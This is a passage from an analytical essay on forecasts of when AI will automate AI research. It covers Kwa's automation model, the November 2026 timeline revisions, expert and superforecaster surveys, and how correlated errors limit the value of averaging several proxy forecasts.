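C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research. The width w (1/v in Kwa's notation) measures how slowly automation rises as models become more capable. Kwa puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and w between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times the effective compute if w is 1.5, and 67 times if w is 4.2.

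In a rough version of the forecast, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation is a rise of 5.1 on the logit scale, which takes 5.1 × w/ln 13 years. Automation therefore reaches 99% at the start of 2029 if w is 1.5, in autumn 2031 if it is 2.85 and in spring 2034 if it is 4.2. Kwa's full model, which also includes diminishing returns, slower compute growth after 2029 and faster research as automation spreads, gives a median date of 2032.

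METR describes several of the model's assumptions as deliberately conservative, including that time horizons never grow faster than exponentially and that AI never automates all of the research. Kwa concludes that under any reasonable model, superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. One reader replied that the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 was implausibly high, and doubted that measurements of uplift would narrow the range much.

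The reader has a point, because the model assumes an S-curve over the long run and the data cover only its lower half. If f was between 25% and 50% in 2026, nobody has yet observed how it behaves between 50% and 99%. Kwa says a backtest on earlier years is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. If the last 10% of research needs abilities that improve more slowly than the rest, the curve would flatten early, and a fit to the first half would not predict this.

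### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic, published in autumn 2026, changed several forecasts within days. It estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

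Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi puts the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. METR's result gave him little reason to change his dates because he had expected it, as Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

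The estimate calls for caution because it compares progress on the ECI since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and ratios of slopes over such short windows are unreliable. It also depends on which models are included. According to Zvi, the released models alone could still support the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate had not changed. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that view hard to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. Outsiders can't check those models, and Anthropic had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted. A forecast for 2027 has to assume that the feedback seen over one year will continue to strengthen, which those bottlenecks would prevent.

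Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. He found that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict, and that the gap was widening. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable records. METR found acceleration on the ECI, which consists of the kind of benchmarks Naam distrusts, so its finding doesn't settle the dispute.

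Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats programming tasks whose results are easy to check as a separate class, on which AI has advanced much further. Models could therefore complete checkable tasks that take a person a working month well before they complete research of the same length, where judging the result is often the hard part. A forecaster would need a separate threshold for each class.

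### Surveys and panels

Broad surveys give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap between the 2023 medians is hard to explain by differences in the technology, since machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Some of the gap may reflect the time companies need to adopt AI, and some probably reflects the wording of the questions, which can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

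Survey respondents don't have to extrapolate a trend explicitly, but their forecasts still depend on assumptions about whether it will continue and how test results relate to work. Someone who expects AI to keep improving quickly on tests and still answers 2047 must think either that test results will become less closely related to work or that progress on the tests will eventually slow. A survey that records only the year can't show which of these the respondent believes.

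In a small pilot survey in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018. This would be a threefold acceleration. The median answers were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

METR then asked how particular test results would change those answers. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5%. Results above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would give neither group much new information, because many participants already expected the benchmark to saturate by 2027. The percentages are not very reliable because so few people took part. Still, most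 of the disagreement about acceleration depended on one result that evaluators could in principle measure, performance on month-long tasks, which are the same length as Kwa and colleagues' threshold.

The two groups still disagreed widely about what would follow. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Better proxies for AI research would do little to resolve this disagreement, because it is about how faster research would affect the rest of the world.

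### Combining several proxies

If every proxy can fail, using several should help, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose k forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

Averaging three forecasts that each have a typical error of two years reduces the error to 1.2 years if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 1.9 years, so the second and third forecasts add almost no accuracy.

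AI proxies often share sources of error. The ECI, a mathematics index and a vendor's table of benchmark scores may all include the same tests, so one faulty answer key or leaked set of questions could raise all of them. Even separate tests are run on the same models. In Costa's audit, 16 sources supplied the quantitative results, but so unequally that the evidence was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.85 sources of equal size.

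In August the AI Futures Project found that its three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had set the parameters without calculating the results, and he took the agreement as some reason for confidence. That is reasonable, since the three proxies measure quite different things. But he chose all the parameters himself, and the project acknowledges that its authors may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. All three methods also use the same forecast of effective compute, which in August implied growth of 15 ECI points a year. If that growth slows, all three dates will be too early.

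Even forecasters who share a model can disagree. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything had not converged over the past couple of years, although the two work together and see the same data. One of them agreed that this was a growing worry. They disagree mostly about parameters that nobody has been able to settle by measurement, and averaging their dates would not reduce that disagreement.

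A better combination would include at least one proxy that doesn't depend on automatic scoring, such as the share of code that maintainers accept or how often a company's agents finish research tasks without help. The forecaster should calculate a date from each proxy before combining any of them. In the worked example, METR's tasks give June 2027 as the date when AI can do a working month of tidy, checkable work. OpenAI's research tasks give January 2029 as the date when it can do a working month of what AI companies actually hand over. The average, around April 2028, is no more likely to be right than either date, because the two dates are for different abilities.
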